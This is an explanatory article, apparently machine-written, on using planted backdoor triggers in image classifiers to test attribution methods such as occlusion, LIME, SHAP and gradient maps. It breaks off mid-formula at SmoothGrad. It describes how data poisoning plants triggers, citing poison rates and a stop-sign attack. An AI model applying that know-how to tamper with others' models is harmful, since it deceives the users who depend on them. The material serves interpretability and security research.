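# Forward and Backward Attribution Methods for Locating Backdoor Triggers in Image Models

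## What is a backdoor trigger, and why does it test an explanation?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but it outputs a label the attacker chose, called the target label, whenever a pattern called the trigger appears in the picture. The trigger can be as simple as a coloured square in one corner. Many papers call backdoors "trojans". Backdoors worry security researchers because companies often use models that somebody else trained.

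Researchers also use backdoors to test attribution methods, which are tools that try to show which pixels of a picture caused a prediction. It is normally very hard to tell whether such a tool is right, but with a backdoor, somebody chose the pixels in advance. A researcher can plant a trigger, run the tool on a picture that contains it, and check whether the tool highlights it. Experiments of this kind compare forward methods, which change the picture and measure the effect on the output, with backward methods, which pass a signal from the output back through the network. The question is which kind is better at finding small triggers, and how useful that answer is.

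### What a classifier computes

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each class it can recognise. Many of the experiments use networks for ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The last layer of such a network produces raw scores, the logits, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

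p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all the classes. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

An attribution method explains one number, which can be either a class's logit or its probability. The two can behave differently because a class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the second logit changes, falling from 1 to −1, the probability of the first class rises to 0.84 although its own logit is still 2. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, count the choice between logit and probability among the settings that change the explanation.

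### How an attacker plants a trigger

The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means tampering with the training images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if it does well on a set of held-out images. The dishonest trainer copies a share of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them the target label, and trains the network on the originals and copies together. This changes the network's weights but not the architecture the customer specified.

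Lin, Lee and Celik (2021), in *What Do You See?*, write the stamping step as a formula:

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

In this formula, x is the original image, x′ is the stamped image, Δ is the pattern, and M is the trigger mask, a grid that records which pixels the trigger covers. The formula multiplies pixel by pixel, so the pattern replaces the original pixel where M is 1 and leaves it unchanged where M is 0. A value between 0 and 1 would blend the two, making the trigger partly transparent. To put a white square in the bottom right corner, the attacker sets M to 1 inside that square and 0 elsewhere, and makes Δ white there.

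In Lin and colleagues' example, the trigger is a yellow square and the target label is "tench", a freshwater fish. The backdoored network correctly labels a photograph of a harvester in a field, but it labels the same photograph "tench" when the yellow square is added to the bottom right corner. The square has the same effect on any other photograph.

Training produces this rule because the stamped images come from many different classes and share only the trigger, which makes it the only reliable guide to their new label. Few stamped images are needed. Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, poisoned 5% of their training set. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, poisoned one image in 3,000 for each of their patch triggers, and those triggers succeeded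 on test images between 92% and 98% of the time.

The customer's check on held-out pictures does not reveal the backdoor, because those pictures contain no trigger. Gu and colleagues backdoored a traffic-sign detector, among other networks, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, yet it classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

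### Attribution maps and the two families

An attribution map gives each pixel, or each small region, a score for how much it contributed to one prediction on one picture. It usually appears as a heatmap laid over the picture, and many papers call it a saliency map. In some maps the scores are signed, so a pixel can count for or against a label. The map always concerns a single output, which for the stamped harvester is "tench", the label the network gave.

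Forward methods, also called perturbation-based or black-box methods, alter part of the picture, run the network again and record how much the output changes. If removing a region makes the score for "tench" fall sharply, that region gets a high attribution. Occlusion, feature ablation and LIME all work this way but choose the regions differently. The analyst needs only to submit pictures and read the outputs, so these methods also work on a model whose weights are secret. However, producing one attribution map takes many runs of the network.

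Backward methods run the image through the network once, pick an output, and pass a signal from that output back through the layers towards the pixels. The signal is usually a gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one input value changed very slightly. Backward methods include plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, as well as some methods that replace the gradient with another quantity. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced one of these, DeepLIFT, which scores every input in a single backward pass after the prediction. The analyst needs access to the network's internals, which is why Lin and colleagues and Ya and colleagues classify the gradient methods as "white-box".

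A forward method measures how the model's output changes when part of the image is removed, whereas a gradient measures how the output would change if the image changed very slightly, so the two may not agree.

### The trigger as an answer key

When two attribution maps disagree about an ordinary photograph, nobody can tell which one is right. A network might recognise a harvester by its wheels, its outline or the field around it, and a person can't tell which by looking at the picture. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) call the lack of correct explanations to compare against a fundamental challenge for the whole field. They add that it lets researchers choose their own evaluation settings, with nothing to show which are best.

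The older ways round the problem all have drawbacks. Researchers can ask people to rate the maps, but this is slow and expensive, and people tend to reward maps that match what they themselves would look at. They can compare the map with a box that someone drew around the object, but the box shows where the harvester is, which may not be what the network used. Or they can delete the highest-scoring pixels and see whether accuracy drops. However, a picture full of holes is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may drop for that reason alone. Retraining the network on pictures with holes solves this, but it takes a lot of computing and, as Yang and colleagues point out, the retrained network is no longer the one the map was meant to explain. Deletion tests also resemble what forward methods do, so they are poorly suited to comparing the two families.

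A triggered image avoids much of this. The two harvester photographs, one clean and one with the yellow square, are identical outside the mask. The network labels the first "harvester" and the second "tench", so the pixels under the mask caused the change. This small controlled experiment makes the trigger mask M a known correct answer against which to check an explanation. A good attribution map for "tench" should light up where M is 1 and stay dark elsewhere. Lin and colleagues used only test images that the network labels correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it.

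The harvester picture also shows how badly a map can fail. On the clean photograph, the map that Lin and colleagues print highlights the harvester. On the stamped photograph, it highlights the hay most strongly and leaves the yellow square unmarked. A reader who didn't know about the trigger might invent a reason why hay looks like a fish. Since we know the square is the trigger, the simplest conclusion is that the map is wrong, because the hay is in both photographs and the label changed only when the square was added.

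The scoring needs no human judge, and the experimenter has to train the backdoored network only once. Researchers have since used backdoors to test more than pixel attribution. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses them to test methods that trace a prediction back to the training images responsible for it, again because the experimenter knows the correct answer, in this case which training images were poisoned.

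### Two assumptions behind the key

The first assumption is that the backdoored model uses the whole trigger and only the trigger. The comparison of the two harvester photographs shows only that the pixels under the mask, taken together, flipped the label. The model may not have needed all of them, and something else in the picture may have helped.

Suppose the network has learned to respond to only one corner of the yellow square. An attribution method that correctly highlights that corner will score lower for missing the rest of the square. Lin and colleagues note that a trojaned model may not rely on the whole trigger area, and they added a second score to allow for this. Ya and colleagues raise the problem more forcefully, because they found that backdoored models also respond to patterns quite unlike the original trigger, a tendency known as trigger generalisation.

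The trigger may also not be the only thing that changed the prediction, and Yang and colleagues object that the benchmark of Lin and colleagues does not guarantee that it was. How serious this is depends on the kind of backdoor. In the attacks described so far, the attacker changes the label of each stamped image. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this dirty-label poisoning. In a clean-label attack, the attacker stamps only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. Ya and colleagues reject clean-label attacks for testing explanations because the resulting network may combine the trigger with the genuine features of the class. They also reject triggers that spread a faint pattern or a slight distortion over the whole image. The mask for such a trigger would cover the whole image, so a map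 could hardly highlight anything outside it.

Even a dirty-label patch can be only part of what causes the output. Two of the four patch triggers that Casper and colleagues planted work on one class only. For instance, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but training also included green stars on other objects with their labels unchanged. The output "orangutan" therefore depends on the star and the wallet together, and a mask that marks only the star is, strictly speaking, an incomplete answer key. To make the network learn the patch itself, the researchers varied its colours, added noise, moved it to random places and blurred its edges so that the network could not rely on a sharp border. Treating the patch as the whole cause is probably safest when it works on any picture, but even then it is an approximation.

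The second assumption is that the analyst already has an image containing the trigger. An attribution method explains a prediction on a given image, and without a triggered image there is no "tench" prediction to explain. An experimenter can stamp the trigger onto as many images as necessary, but someone who only suspects a backdoor cannot.

### How small is a small trigger?

Papers give trigger sizes in pixels, which are hard to compare because the images also differ in size. The table therefore gives each trigger's size as a share of the image. For the triggers of Lin and colleagues, the share is based on an assumed image size of 224×224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet networks.

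| Trigger (pixels) | Image (pixels) | Share of the image | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 224×224 | 0.8% | Lin and colleagues |
| 3×3 | 32×32 | 0.9% | Ya and colleagues |
| 40×40 | 224×224 | 3% | Lin and colleagues |
| 60×60 | 224×224 | 7% | Lin and colleagues |
| 64×64 | 224×224 | 8% | Casper and colleagues |

"Small" thus covers a tenfold range, and a result for a trigger that fills 8% of the picture need not hold for one that fills 0.8%. A map that highlighted as many pixels as the trigger contains, but chose them at random, would hit on average 8% of the larger trigger and 0.8% of the smaller. The number of pixels in the trigger also matters. A 3×3 trigger and a 20×20 trigger can take up nearly the same fraction of their images, but the first has nine pixels and the second has 400. A method that scores blocks a dozen pixels wide could fit a block inside the second trigger but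 could not isolate the first, which is smaller than a single block.

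## How do occlusion, feature ablation and LIME find the pixels that matter?

Occlusion, feature ablation and LIME remove regions of a picture rather than single pixels, because removing one pixel out of 50,000 rarely changes a network's prediction. Occlusion and feature ablation remove one region at a time, while LIME removes many at once.

A program can't simply delete pixels, since the network expects a full grid of numbers. It has to put something else in their place, such as black, grey or a blur, and this replacement is the fill value. If x is the picture to explain, R is a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and c is the fill, the altered picture is

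x_R = (1 − R)·x + R·c

This is the stamping formula again, with the region in place of the trigger mask and the fill in place of the trigger pattern. The effect of removing the region is the drop in the score:

a(R) = f(x) − f(x_R)

Here f is the network's score for one label, such as "tench". Suppose the network gives "tench" a probability of 0.99 on the stamped photograph and 0.02 once a grey patch covers the yellow square, a drop of 0.97. A grey patch over the hay might leave the probability at 0.98, a drop of only 0.01.

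### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a network recognises an object itself or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. As an attribution method, occlusion works like this:

1. Choose the width of a square window and a stride, which is the number of pixels the window moves each time.
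2. Place the window in the top left corner, fill it, run the network and record the drop a(R).
3. Move the window by one stride and repeat until it has covered the whole picture.
4. Give each pixel the average drop over all the windows that covered it.

If W_p is the set of windows that covered pixel p, the last step is

A(p) = (1/|W_p|) Σ a(R), summed over the windows R in W_p

Zeiler and Fergus skipped the averaging and plotted the probability at each window position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with the grey square sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most likely label. In a photograph of a car, text on the car produced the strongest response in a late layer, but the output was most sensitive to covering the wheel. Strong activity inside a network is therefore not good evidence that the label depends on that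 activity, which is a reason to measure the output directly.

An occlusion window much wider than the trigger covers it from many positions, so the map shows a blob larger than the trigger. A much narrower window may leave enough of the trigger visible to keep the backdoor working, and then the score never drops. For example, a 20×20 window covers only a ninth of a 60×60 trigger.

### Feature ablation and the grid problem

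Feature ablation divides the picture into fixed groups of pixels before it starts, with every pixel in exactly one group. It fills one group, runs the network, records the drop, restores the group and goes on to the next. Every pixel p in group G_k gets the same score:

A(p) = f(x) − f(x_{G_k})

The groups in feature ablation can have any shape, but Lin and colleagues used a regular grid. If the cells are square and the fill is the same, this is equivalent to occlusion with a stride equal to the window's width.

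A fixed grid can only draw shapes made of whole cells, which limits how well it can outline a trigger. The usual measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the highlighted region and the trigger, divided by the area the two cover together. Take a grid of 20-pixel cells and a 20×20 trigger. If the trigger lies exactly in one cell, and feature ablation marks that cell, the IoU is 1.0. Now shift the trigger by 10 pixels to the right and 10 pixels down. It covers a quarter of each of four cells, and the best possible scores are much lower:

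| Cells marked | Pixels marked | Pixels shared with the trigger | Pixels covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 700 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,600 | 0.25 |

Feature ablation has found the right place, but the score it gives that place has fallen by at least three quarters, although the network and the trigger are the same as before. Occlusion with a 20-pixel window and a stride of 10 would avoid this, because one of its windows lies exactly over the shifted trigger. In general, the nearest window is at most half a stride from the trigger in each direction, so a smaller stride gives a better fit but requires more runs of the network.

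Lin and colleagues use the grid to explain two results. Occlusion and feature ablation both did better when the trigger was always in the bottom right corner than when its position was random, and occlusion generally did better than feature ablation on small triggers. The explanation is plausible, but a trigger in the corner may not line up with the grid. An image 224 pixels wide holds eleven 20-pixel cells with four pixels left over. If the grid starts at the top left, a 20×20 trigger in the bottom right corner crosses the grid lines, and marking only the cell that contains most of it gives an IoU of 0.47.

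### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many regions at once and then uses regression to work out how much each one contributed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier. For a text classifier the regions are words. For an image classifier they are superpixels, groups of adjacent pixels of similar colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default procedure for images:

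1. Divide the picture into superpixels, often about 100 of them.
2. Toss a fair coin for each superpixel to decide whether to keep it or remove it. Write the result as a list z, with z_j = 1 if superpixel j stays and 0 if it goes.
3. Build the altered picture by filling each removed superpixel with its own average colour.
4. Run the network on the altered picture and record the score y.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 samples.
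6. Give each sample a weight that is higher the more of the original picture it keeps.
7. Fit a linear model that predicts y from z. The coefficient of each superpixel is its attribution.

The weight of a sample depends only on q, the share of superpixels it keeps:

π = exp(−(1 − √q)² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.25

A sample that keeps everything has weight 1, one that keeps half has weight 0.50, and one that keeps a quarter has weight 0.14. The linear model then has the coefficients β that minimise

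Σ_i π_i (y_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ Σ_j β_j²

The first part is the weighted squared error over the samples. The second is a small penalty on large coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui show that this penalty has little effect with 1,000 samples and about 100 superpixels.

The "local" in LIME's name refers to the sample weights, which are supposed to make the explanation fit the area around the original picture. But when a fair coin flip decides whether to keep each of 100 superpixels, about 95% of samples keep between 40 and 60 of them. Hardly any sample is close to the original, so LIME with these settings mostly describes how the network behaves when about half the picture is missing.

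A trigger that fits inside one superpixel is an easy case for LIME. If the backdoor works regardless of the background, the score for "tench" is close to 1 when that superpixel is kept and close to 0 when it is removed. A linear model can fit this pattern with a coefficient close to 1 for the trigger's superpixel and close to 0 for all the others. Ordinary objects don't fit a linear model as well, so the explanation depends more on which random samples LIME draws. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, ran LIME three times on a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, with 100 samples each time, and got three noticeably different explanations. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. They should converge quickly for an isolated trigger, since the linear model leaves almost no error to average out.

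LIME usually displays the five superpixels with the highest positive coefficients. If the trigger occupies only one of them, the other four are false positives, so an analyst looking for a trigger should check the coefficients as well as the picture.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that superpixels can't explain some model behaviour. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" because of the tint over the whole picture. A trigger that tints the whole picture would cause the same difficulty for all three methods.

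### When half of the trigger is enough

Removing regions one at a time can miss a trigger completely if the trigger contains more than the network needs. Suppose the two halves of a trigger, A and B, lie in separate regions and either half alone produces the target label. For simplicity, let the score be 1 when the backdoor works and 0 when it does not. The table compares this trigger with one that works only if both halves are present.

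| Half A | Half B | Score if either half suffices | Score if both halves are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1 | 1 |
| kept | removed | 1 | 0 |
| removed | kept | 1 | 0 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0 |

When either half of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, feature ablation removes A and records no drop, because B keeps the backdoor working. It then restores A and removes B, again with no drop. The map is blank over the trigger, even though the trigger alone causes the label. Occlusion gives the same result unless its window is large enough to cover both halves. When both halves are needed, removing either one switches the backdoor off, so each half gets the full drop of 1.

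LIME includes samples in which both halves are missing. Its coefficient for A is roughly the average score with A kept minus the average score with A removed. When either half suffices, the average is 1 with A kept and 0.5 with A removed, so the coefficient is 0.5. When both halves are needed, the averages are 0.5 and 0, so the coefficient is also 0.5. The proximity weights hardly change this, because almost all samples keep about half the image. LIME therefore finds the trigger in both cases, but its coefficients do not show which case applies. Feature ablation distinguishes the two cases but finds the trigger in only one, so an analyst would learn more from running both methods than from either alone.

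LIME's advantage shrinks if the trigger is split across many superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on a picture of a handwritten digit, using an artificial detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a chosen shape is bright. They found that when the shape spans p superpixels, each one gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), which is 0.5 for two superpixels, 0.25 for three and 0.125 for four. The formula also holds if any one superpixel is enough to set off the detector, because each one then matters only when all the others are missing. If a large trigger covered six superpixels, each would get only about 0.03, which other parts of the picture could easily exceed.

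Real backdoored networks probably lie between the two extremes in the table. In one example, Lin and colleagues replaced nearly all of a small trigger with the original pixels and tested AlexNet, an older image network. The network still gave the wrong label because of the few remaining trigger pixels. Such a network would hardly react to a window covering half of the trigger.

Partial redundancy can be easier to see in the logit than in the probability. Suppose "tench" has a logit of 12, "harvester" has 4, and the other classes are negligible. The probability of "tench" is then 0.9997. If covering half of the trigger lowers the "tench" logit to 8, the probability only falls to 0.98. Lin and colleagues describe their forward methods as measuring changes in probability.

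### Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP

Two related forward methods rest on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are regions. Start with a completely filled picture, restore the regions one at a time in random order, and credit each region with the change in score when it returns. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

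φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of regions that leaves out region j, d is the number of regions, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible. Shapley value sampling estimates the average from a limited number of random orders. KernelSHAP instead fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count this among the cases where methods that look different compute the same quantity. In the example with two halves, if either half suffices, the first to return gets all the credit, and if both are needed, the second does. Each half averages 0.5 in both cases, as with LIME. The two methods differ when the trigger has more pieces, because Shapley values always add up to the total change in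 score. If a trigger has four pieces and all are needed, each gets a Shapley value of 0.25, twice its LIME coefficient.

### Superpixels and the edges of the trigger

LIME divides the image into regions, called superpixels, before it runs the network. Its default algorithm, quickshift, treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for position and three for colour, and groups points that lie close together. A yellow square differs in colour from the hay beside it, so it tends to form its own superpixel, with a border that follows the trigger's edge. If LIME gives that superpixel the highest coefficient, it outlines the trigger exactly. A fixed grid could do this only if the trigger happened to line up with it. Lin and colleagues show an example in which LIME's highlighted region matches a 40×40 trigger perfectly.

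Some of LIME's accuracy on triggers therefore comes from the way the triggers look. Quickshift would outline a yellow square just as neatly if the network ignored it, although the regression should then give the square a coefficient near zero. The advantage should be smaller for triggers that resemble their surroundings, have blurred edges like the patches of Casper and colleagues, or have several colours, since quickshift may split these into pieces. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME favours sharp boundaries between superpixels, and that noise and partly hidden objects can spoil the segmentation.

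LIME's explanation also depends on the segmentation algorithm. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared quickshift with three alternatives on biological images and found that the regions LIME selected varied strongly. Quickshift agreed least with the areas that people had marked as relevant, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. People's markings do not show what a network uses, so this ranking may not hold for triggers. But if the algorithm can change the explanation this much, a trigger study ought to report which one it used.

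The main trigger studies leave unclear how LIME divided the images into regions. Lin and colleagues state that they used each method's default settings, which for LIME's usual software would mean quickshift. The README for their code, published by the GitHub user yslin013 as *evalxai*, lists the trigger types, trigger sizes and commands to run but does not mention LIME's regions. Ya and colleagues describe their datasets, triggers and training in detail, but not LIME's regions. In some of their tests LIME matched a nine-pixel trigger almost perfectly, which is possible only if the regions fitted the trigger very closely or were smaller than it. Anyone repeating either experiment would have to guess this setting, which could decide how well LIME does.

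### A fill value can hide the trigger

If the fill has the same colour as the trigger, covering the trigger does not change the picture, so the score does not drop and the map does not highlight the trigger. This is a real risk, because Zeiler and Fergus used a grey window and Lin and colleagues used grey squares as triggers. It is also easy to choose grey by accident, because many networks, including the one Zeiler and Fergus trained, take pictures from which the average colour has been subtracted. For these networks, a fill of zero is the average colour, which is usually closer to grey than to black.

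The fill can also act as a trigger. If a network has learned to respond to a grey square anywhere in the picture, a grey window of about the right size would activate the backdoor wherever it was placed, and covering the real trigger would only replace it with another.

LIME can miss a plain trigger because, by default, it replaces each superpixel with that superpixel's average colour. A plain yellow square has sharp edges, which help LIME isolate it. But if the square forms its own superpixel, the average colour is yellow, so LIME replaces the trigger with an identical copy and gives it a coefficient of zero. Garreau and Mardaoui warn more generally that an important region can get a coefficient near zero if the fill resembles it.

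Yet LIME located the grey squares of Lin and colleagues and the small white square of Ya and colleagues. Either the researchers used a fixed fill colour, or some detail of the triggers or regions kept the fill from matching the trigger exactly. A fixed fill seems more likely, but it would differ from the default that Garreau and Mardaoui describe.

The simplest protection is to run the method twice with contrasting fills, such as black and white, since a plain trigger cannot match both. Another option is a patch of random pixel values, which *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes as a later variant of occlusion. Random pixels are unlikely to match any trigger, but they look even less like part of a photograph than a single-color fill does.

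### Filled pictures are unlike the training data

Hooker and colleagues argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that accuracy in a deletion test may drop merely because the altered pictures are unlike the training data. The same objection applies to forward methods, because their attributions are also drops in score on altered pictures.

For triggers, the objection is probably less serious than it sounds. Occlusion makes the same kind of hole everywhere, so if holes alone lowered the score for "tench", they would lower it over the hay as well as over the yellow square, and the trigger would still stand out. LIME's regression likewise compares samples with and without a given superpixel, and on average both groups are missing the same amount of the rest of the image. The greater danger is that the backdoor stops working in partly masked pictures,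 since the attacker trained it on whole photographs. If it often failed when half the photograph was grey, the trigger's coefficient in LIME would shrink.

Retraining, the remedy that Hooker and colleagues proposed, cannot explain an existing backdoor because it produces a different network. Redundant features also make it harder to score maps this way. Hooker and colleagues note that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

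In their scoring, Lin and colleagues replace the highlighted region with the original pixels from the clean photograph and check whether the correct label returns. They argue that this avoids strange pictures because the clean and stamped photographs both resemble the training data. This is a good solution for scoring, although a partly restored picture may contain a fragment of the trigger, and the training set had no such fragments. It does not help the forward methods, because an analyst with a suspicious picture has no clean copy to take pixels from and still has to fill regions with something else.

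A more realistic fill comes closer to solving the problem for the analyst. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes a version of LIME that replaces the usual grey with content from a generative model, which paints in something plausible based on the rest of the picture. In the terms of Sarpong and Commey, this moves from a fixed reference towards a conditional value, the average score over realistic pictures that share the visible regions:

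v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

If the region covers the whole yellow square, a good generative model should fill it with hay, and the result would be close to the clean photograph. But if the region covers only part of the square, the model may extend the visible yellow into it and restore the trigger that LIME was meant to remove.

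## How do gradient methods find them, and how can they miss a trigger?

The plain gradient needs no fill value, because it removes nothing. For pixel p the attribution is the gradient of the score f for one label:

g_p = ∂f(x)/∂x_p

If g_p is 0.5, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.005. Many papers call this method backpropagation or saliency, and most other backward methods modify it to fix its flaws.

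### From the output back to the pixels

Image networks are built mainly from convolutions and ReLUs. A convolution slides small filters over the picture, or over the output of the layer before, and computes a weighted sum at each position. A ReLU then keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The plain gradient works like this:

1. Run the picture through the network and record which ReLUs are on, meaning that they received a positive number.
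2. Pick the output to explain, such as the logit of "tench". Give it a signal of 1 and every other output a signal of 0.
3. Go back one layer at a time. Multiply the signal by the layer's weights, and set it to zero wherever the ReLU was off.
4. At the pixels, merge the three colour channels into one score, for example by adding up their absolute values.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the whole calculation as a product of matrices:

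g = W_1ᵀ M_1 · W_2ᵀ M_2 · … · W_nᵀ v

Here W_l holds the weights of layer l, M_l has a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and v picks the output. For a given pattern of ReLUs, the network is a linear function, and the gradient is the list of its coefficients. A different image switches on different ReLUs, which changes the coefficients.

Taking absolute values in step 4 removes the information about whether each pixel raises or lowers the score. Yang and colleagues warn that this and other post-processing choices change the map.

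### A slight change is not a removal

Occlusion measures the drop in the score when a region R disappears under a fill c. The gradient can estimate the same drop without covering anything:

f(x) − f(x_R) ≈ Σ g_p (x_p − c_p), summed over the pixels p in R

The estimate is exact if the network is linear between the original picture and the covered one. A backdoored network usually isn't, because the backdoor switches off somewhere between the two.

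The failure is easiest to see in a function of one variable. Let t be the strength of the trigger as some unit inside the network detects it, and let the score be

f(t) = 1 − ReLU(1 − t)

The score rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At t = 2 the gradient is 0, because a slightly weaker trigger would work just as well, but setting t to 0 lowers the score by 1. This is saturation, and Sarpong and Commey note that it can leave a feature with a gradient near zero even when the feature strongly affects the prediction. A single ReLU is flat only when it is off, so a network needs at least two steps to produce a ceiling. In the example, ReLU(1 − t) reduces the "tench" score by less as the trigger gets stronger, and stops reducing it once t reaches 1.

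Not all flatness matters. Suppose again that "tench" has a logit of 12, "harvester" has 4 and the other classes are negligible. The gradient of the probability is then

∂p/∂x_p = p(1 − p) · (∂z_tench/∂x_p − ∂z_harvester/∂x_p)

When p is 0.9997, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.0003, so every gradient is tiny. But the factor is the same for every pixel, so it cancels out when software rescales the map to make its largest value 1, as it normally does.

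Saturation does harm when it affects some features more than others. Add a little evidence from the hay, with strength u, to the score:

f(t, u) = 1 − ReLU(1 − t) + 0.1u

At t = 2 and u = 1, the attributions are as follows, with 0 standing for an absent feature.

| Method | Trigger | Hay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Removing the feature | 1 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.1 |

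After rescaling, the gradient map shows bright hay and a dark trigger, although the trigger matters ten times as much as the hay. The failed harvester map of Lin and colleagues has the same pattern, but nothing shows that saturation caused it.

It is hard to say how often real backdoors saturate. There is some reason to expect saturation, because the attacker trains the network with the trigger at full strength and never trains it to respond to small changes in the trigger. But plain gradients do find many triggers, so the response at full strength can't be completely flat in most networks.

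Saturation also affects the trigger with two halves, A and B. If either half is enough, the score behaves like 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), and with both halves at 1, both gradients are 0. If both halves are needed, the score behaves like ReLU(A + B − 1), and both gradients are 1. The plain gradient therefore succeeds and fails in the same cases as feature ablation, even though the gradient is a backward method and ablation is a forward one.

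### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between the picture and a baseline b, a picture that stands for the absence of any feature. The baseline is often black. The attribution of pixel p is

IG_p = (x_p − b_p) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_p (b + α(x − b)) dα

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of steps, K.
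2. Make K blends of the baseline and the picture, from nearly all baseline to nearly all picture.
3. Compute the plain gradient for each blend.
4. Average the K gradients and multiply each pixel's average by x_p − b_p.

In the example, as t rises from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the trigger an attribution of 1. The attributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(b), apart from approximation error. For the trigger with two halves, each half gets 0.5 in both cases, as with LIME.

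The baseline serves the same purpose as a fill value and has the same risk. A trigger pixel that already has the baseline's colour gets no attribution, because x_p − b_p is 0.

If the baseline is the clean photograph, which differs from the stamped one only by the trigger, x_p − b_p is 0 everywhere outside the trigger mask. The map then can't highlight anything outside the mask, so the method would locate the trigger perfectly even in a network whose output didn't depend on it.

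DeepLIFT, which scores every input in one backward pass, also compares the picture with a reference. Sixt and colleagues describe it as backpropagation with finite differences in place of infinitesimal ones. In the example above, it would divide the change in the score, 1, by the change in t, 2, and pass back 0.5, where the plain gradient passes back 0. So not every backward method has the plain gradient's problem with saturation.

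### Edges and noise

Gradient maps often show the outline of an object instead of its surface. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, explain this with a very small network that has one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are on. Inside a plain area the same ReLUs are on everywhere, so the gradient is the same at every pixel and changes only at an edge. The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

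A single row of pixels shows what this does to a trigger. Let the brightness be 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with the three 1s as the trigger, and let the score add up every rise from one pixel to the next:

f(x) = Σ ReLU(x_{i+1} − x_i)

There is one rise, so the score is 1. The gradient is 1 at the first bright pixel, −1 at the dark pixel before it, and 0 everywhere else. Two of the three trigger pixels therefore have zero gradient, while the dark pixel, which is outside the trigger, has a gradient as large in magnitude as the first bright pixel's. Covering all three trigger pixels with black would lower the score from 1 to 0.

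When a gradient method marks only the edges of a trigger, it misses more of a large trigger than a small one. A 3×3 trigger has eight of its nine pixels on the border, while a 20×20 trigger has 19% of its pixels there and a 60×60 trigger only 7%. Lin and colleagues found that on VGG16, an older network with 16 layers, plain gradients picked out regions around only the edges of large triggers. On ResNet-50 and AlexNet, the regions covered the trigger in the bottom right corner, so the result depends on the network as well as the method.

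Gradients are also noisy. A ReLU network consists of a huge number of linear pieces, and a barely visible change to the picture can move it from one piece to another with quite different coefficients. Neighbouring pixels can therefore get very different scores for no visible reason. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over many copies of the picture with random noise added:

SG_p = (1/N) Σ ∂f/∂x_p (x + ε_i)

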